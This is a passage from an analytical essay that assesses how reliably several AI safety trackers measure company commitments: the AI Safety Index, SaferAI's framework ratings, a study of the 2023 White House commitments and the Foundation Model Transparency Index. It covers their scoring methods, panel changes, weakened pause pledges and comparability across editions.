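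A fall of 0.03 would be clear only if the standard deviation were about 0.12 points or less, whereas neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. The real error is probably larger than in this example, because a reviewer who is strict in one domain is likely to be strict in others.

The panel also changed after the winter edition, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. Suppose all the reviewers graded every domain, and the two who left had scored OpenAI just 0.12 points higher on average than the other six. If Trager grades like those six, the change of panel alone would lower OpenAI's score by 0.03. The institute could largely avoid this problem by also publishing averages for the six reviewers who took part both times.

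OpenAI's overall result changed very little because larger changes in individual domains nearly cancelled out in the average. Its grade fell in risk assessment (from B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-), and rose in current harms (C- to C) and existential safety (D to D+). The summer report names OpenAI as the new leader in risk assessment, even though its grade there fell by two steps.

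The falls for xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss as noise under the same assumptions. xAI's score may have fallen partly because it stopped answering the survey. Participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where xAI's grade fell from C to D, and the missing answers could also have lowered its scores in other domains. Meta began answering and was the only company whose score rose. But DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell slightly further than xAI's, so changes in participation can't explain both falls.

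The reviewers' standards may have risen. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all had a D or D+ for risk assessment in the winter and an F in the summer. Perhaps all three did less testing of their newer models, but a stricter panel would produce the same pattern. The grading sheet for existential safety includes a rising standard by design, because a company's strategy "should scale with its stated ambitions and timelines". This is sensible for judging danger, since a plan that was adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one. But it means that a company can get a lower grade without changing its safety policy.

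The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Because each reviewer weighted the indicators privately instead of using fixed weights, nobody outside the panel can recalculate the summer scores without the two new indicators.

### Better grades after weaker pause commitments

The summer report criticises four companies for weakening their pledges to pause. The grading sheets give more detail on two of them than the frameworks discussed earlier could.

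Google DeepMind had already softened its wording in early 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework contain no pause commitment. In its April 2026 framework, Meta replaced its rules on stopping development and withholding release with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". On this account, both companies get a minus for their pause commitments, and the panel's claim about Meta is correct.

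The timing of these changes makes the grades look strange.

| Company | Latest change to its pause commitment | Framework grade, Winter 2025 | Framework grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | April 2026 | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ | C+ |

The winter edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, so of the four companies, only Anthropic and Meta weakened their pause commitments between the two editions. They are the only two whose framework grades rose. Anthropic's grade for existential safety also rose, from D to D+, although the sheet for that domain describes in detail how the company weakened its commitment.

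A reviewer could regret the lost pause commitments and still conclude that the new documents were better overall. Anthropic had added regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review. Meta had added loss of control as a risk and named the officers responsible for decisions. On the written scale for frameworks, a B requires good coverage of the main risks, defined thresholds and oversight. The scale has no criterion for pausing or for whether a company has loosened its rules since the last edition, so someone who used the grades to look for weakening would draw the wrong conclusion about both companies.

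An error in the evidence may have helped Anthropic slightly. Anthropic promised that outsiders would review, roughly once a year, whether it had followed its own procedures, and the sheet describes this as "a positive change from previous commitments". But Stelling and colleagues had already found the same promise, also limited to procedural compliance, in version 2.2. Comparing the two versions clause by clause would have caught the error.

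The panel graded two unchanged frameworks in both editions, OpenAI's of April 2025 and xAI's of August 2025, which provides an unplanned test of the reviewers' consistency. OpenAI received a C+ both times, while xAI fell from D+ to D. This is weak evidence that the reviewers' standards drifted, because they may have had other information about xAI in mind. The panel could test for drift properly by regrading some of the winter sheets alongside the next set.

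### The panel's views and the institute's campaigns

Some of the panellists hold strong public views on the companies they grade. On the Future of Life Institute's web page for the summer edition, David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell writes that companies have backed away from earlier commitments and plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest.

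A reviewer's strong views don't show that a grade is wrong. People who know a subject best usually have opinions about it, and a reviewer who is harsh on every company hardly affects the ranking. Comparisons over time would be distorted more if reviewers became more alarmed as models improved. Publishing each reviewer's grades under a code number, with a declaration of interests, would let readers check for this.

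The institute is also an advocate, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing measure cooperation with its own projects. One is whether a company completed the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be very open about its models and still reject that ban.

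Mistral's grades raise a related difficulty. The company came last, and one criticism in the report is that its leaders "downplay" and sometimes dismiss the risks of the most advanced AI. A company that sincerely believes these risks are exaggerated could object that the panel is grading its opinions. That objection has some merit for the existential safety grade, but much less for the F for Mistral's safety framework, because Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework and has not done so. An index of commitments would record the broken promise but not the company's opinions.

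### SaferAI's ratings of the texts

Stelling and colleagues rated only the published frameworks, so their study is closer to an index of commitments. They took their 65 criteria from a risk-management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion.

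Anthropic scored 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, which suggests that most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. This is much more than V-Dem's experts provide, and it lets anyone who disputes a score see exactly where they disagree.

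Their scoring procedure provides less evidence about reliability. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because nobody else scored the frameworks independently, the process couldn't show how often two people would have given the same score.

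Splitting the work this way could also distort one of the study's main findings. The best combined score for governance is 75 percent, compared with 39 to 54 percent for the other groups. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. That is plausible, but the researcher who scored governance may also have been more generous. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent between companies, which would not reveal whether one of the two original scorers was stricter than the other.

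Small gaps between companies' overall scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to the overall score. Three such grading decisions would put OpenAI level with or ahead of Anthropic, and the researchers accept that the boundary between 25 and 50 percent isn't always sharp. The overall score is also a poor way to detect weakening. With equal weights, a company that had full marks for a firm pause commitment and then deleted it would lose only about 1.5 points. The real weights differ, but no single criterion could dominate a total made up of so many.

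The individual scores are more useful. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so the researchers could link changes in wording to changes in scores:

- xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and now wrote only that it "may" do so.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".
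- Google DeepMind also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

This is nearly what an index of weakening should do. The main gap is that the study's tables list only the changes that lowered scores. Google DeepMind's newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which a full comparison would include as an improvement.

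The researchers intend to keep their method fixed, which would make future scores comparable. Their first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, so they are not comparable with later ones. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The two organisations' results aren't independent. The institute bases its framework domain on SaferAI's criteria and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel does the grading. High rankings for Anthropic and OpenAI from both organisations are therefore less reassuring than they would be from two separate investigations. Raters can still disagree when they share criteria, as these did about Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed it just below Meta, while the institute's winter panel gave it a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. Stelling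 and colleagues explain that they gave Meta credit for describing its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what companies did after making a promise. Fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in 2023, including testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated content, and Apple joined in July 2024.

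The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and marked an indicator "yes" only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what the excerpt described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, while Apple got four, or 13 percent.

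Using the original words guards well against bias, because the researchers couldn't invent a stricter promise after seeing what a company had done. But some indicators, such as whether a company "advances privacy" or empowers its trust and safety teams, are worded too vaguely for a yes-or-no answer. When scorers disagreed, the team wrote more specific criteria. This improves consistency, but criteria written during the scoring may fit the evidence already found. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should state exactly what would count as fulfilling them.

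A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes", because it can mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published no proof. The worst results were for protecting model weights. The average score was 17 percent, or eight "yes" answers out of 48 across three indicators and 16 companies, and 11 companies scored zero. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how, and they may have had security reasons for saying little. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a public promise deserves public evidence. Their scores are a good measure of how much compliance companies have demonstrated publicly, but many of the zeros should be coded as "undetermined".

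Some of the differences between companies also need care:

- The first signatories had about 17 months to act before the cut-off, while Apple had only five.
- The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, received the six highest scores. This is partly built into the test, since two indicators concern having a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.
- The July 2023 signatories made promises about models more powerful than any then released. For those who signed that September, the promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The same conduct could therefore comply with one version and fall outside the other.
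- To supplement their own search, the researchers asked an AI search service what each company had done that might satisfy each indicator. This favours companies that publish a lot, and it looks for evidence of compliance more than for evidence of a breach.

The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether compliance is getting better or worse. Repeating it would be fairly easy because the text of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 will not change, unlike their own frameworks, which they can rewrite.

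### When an index changes its questions

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford lead. The index has had three editions and measures how much developers disclose about the data, computing power and labour behind their main models, and about the models' capabilities and use. In the first edition, in 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

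They also published how often their scorers agreed, which few makers of AI indices do. Two researchers scored each developer and initially agreed on about 85 percent of the answers. If 37 percent of answers are "yes", as in the final scores, two people guessing "yes" at that rate would agree 53 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.68, which is just enough for tentative conclusions by the usual standard.

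The average score has moved a great deal:

| Edition | Average out of 100 | What changed in the method |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 58 | Developers submitted their own reports |
| 2025 | About 40 | New indicators and several new companies |

In the 2024 edition, developers' reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without that information, the average score would have been about 41, only a little above the previous year's. The higher score reflected real disclosures, but most of the rise came from companies answering a direct request, and scores might fall again if the requests stopped.

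The researchers interpreted the 2025 result as a decline in transparency. That may explain some of the fall, but the edition also had new indicators on subjects such as how companies acquire data, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. New companies can lower the average even if no company becomes more secretive. If ten companies all stay at 58 and three newcomers each score 20, the average falls to 49. Finding out how much transparency declined requires comparing the same companies on the indicators that stayed the same.

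Transparency is also different from safety commitments. A developer could publish everything about its training data and promise nothing about dangerous models, or do the opposite. But the index is a useful warning for anyone measuring commitments over several years, because readers can't directly compare its three averages, even though its indicators are clear and its scores are published.

### What each tracker can answer

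None of these projects can show what share of a company's commitments became weaker in a given year. SaferAI's ratings come closest, because its researchers score the text criterion by criterion and have begun to compare versions. To measure weakening properly, the researchers would need to rate all the older versions, have several people score them independently, and report strengthened commitments as fully as weakened ones.

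The trackers are more useful for narrower questions. A change tracker such as Watchtower is a good place to start for finding out when a rule changed, though it doesn't show how typical the change is. The AI Safety Index, which has well-documented evidence and a qualified panel, is useful for forming an overall opinion of a company, as long as the reader ignores small changes in the score.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | White House study | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
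|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | What do these experts think of a company's safety practices overall? | How much of good risk management does a framework describe? | Which of its 2023 promises can a company show it kept? | How much does a company disclose about its models? |
| Evidence | Public sources and a survey | Framework texts | Companies' own publications | Public information and, from 2024, company reports |
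| Coders | Seven outside experts | Four researchers | University researchers | University-led team |
| Published disagreement | None | Reasons for each score, but no agreement figure | Disagreements used to refine the criteria | Agreement rate for 2023 |
| Aggregation | Private weights, then plain averages | Published weights | Share of "yes" answers | Number of "yes" answers |
| Margin of error | None | None | None | None |
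| Comparable over time? | Only for large changes | Yes, if the method stays fixed | One period only | Only for unchanged indicators and companies |
| Independence | Publisher campaigns on AI policy | Helped one rated company write its framework | Academic | Academic |

The change trackers differ too much from the graded indices to share their columns, but the same points apply to them.

| | Question they can answer | Evidence | Coders | Published disagreement | Aggregation | Margin of error | Comparable over time? | Independence |
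|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change trackers | Which rule did a company change or break, and when? | Policy texts and reports of conduct | Small staffs or one author | None known | Usually a list of cases | None | Dates are, but counts are not | Mostly watchdog groups |
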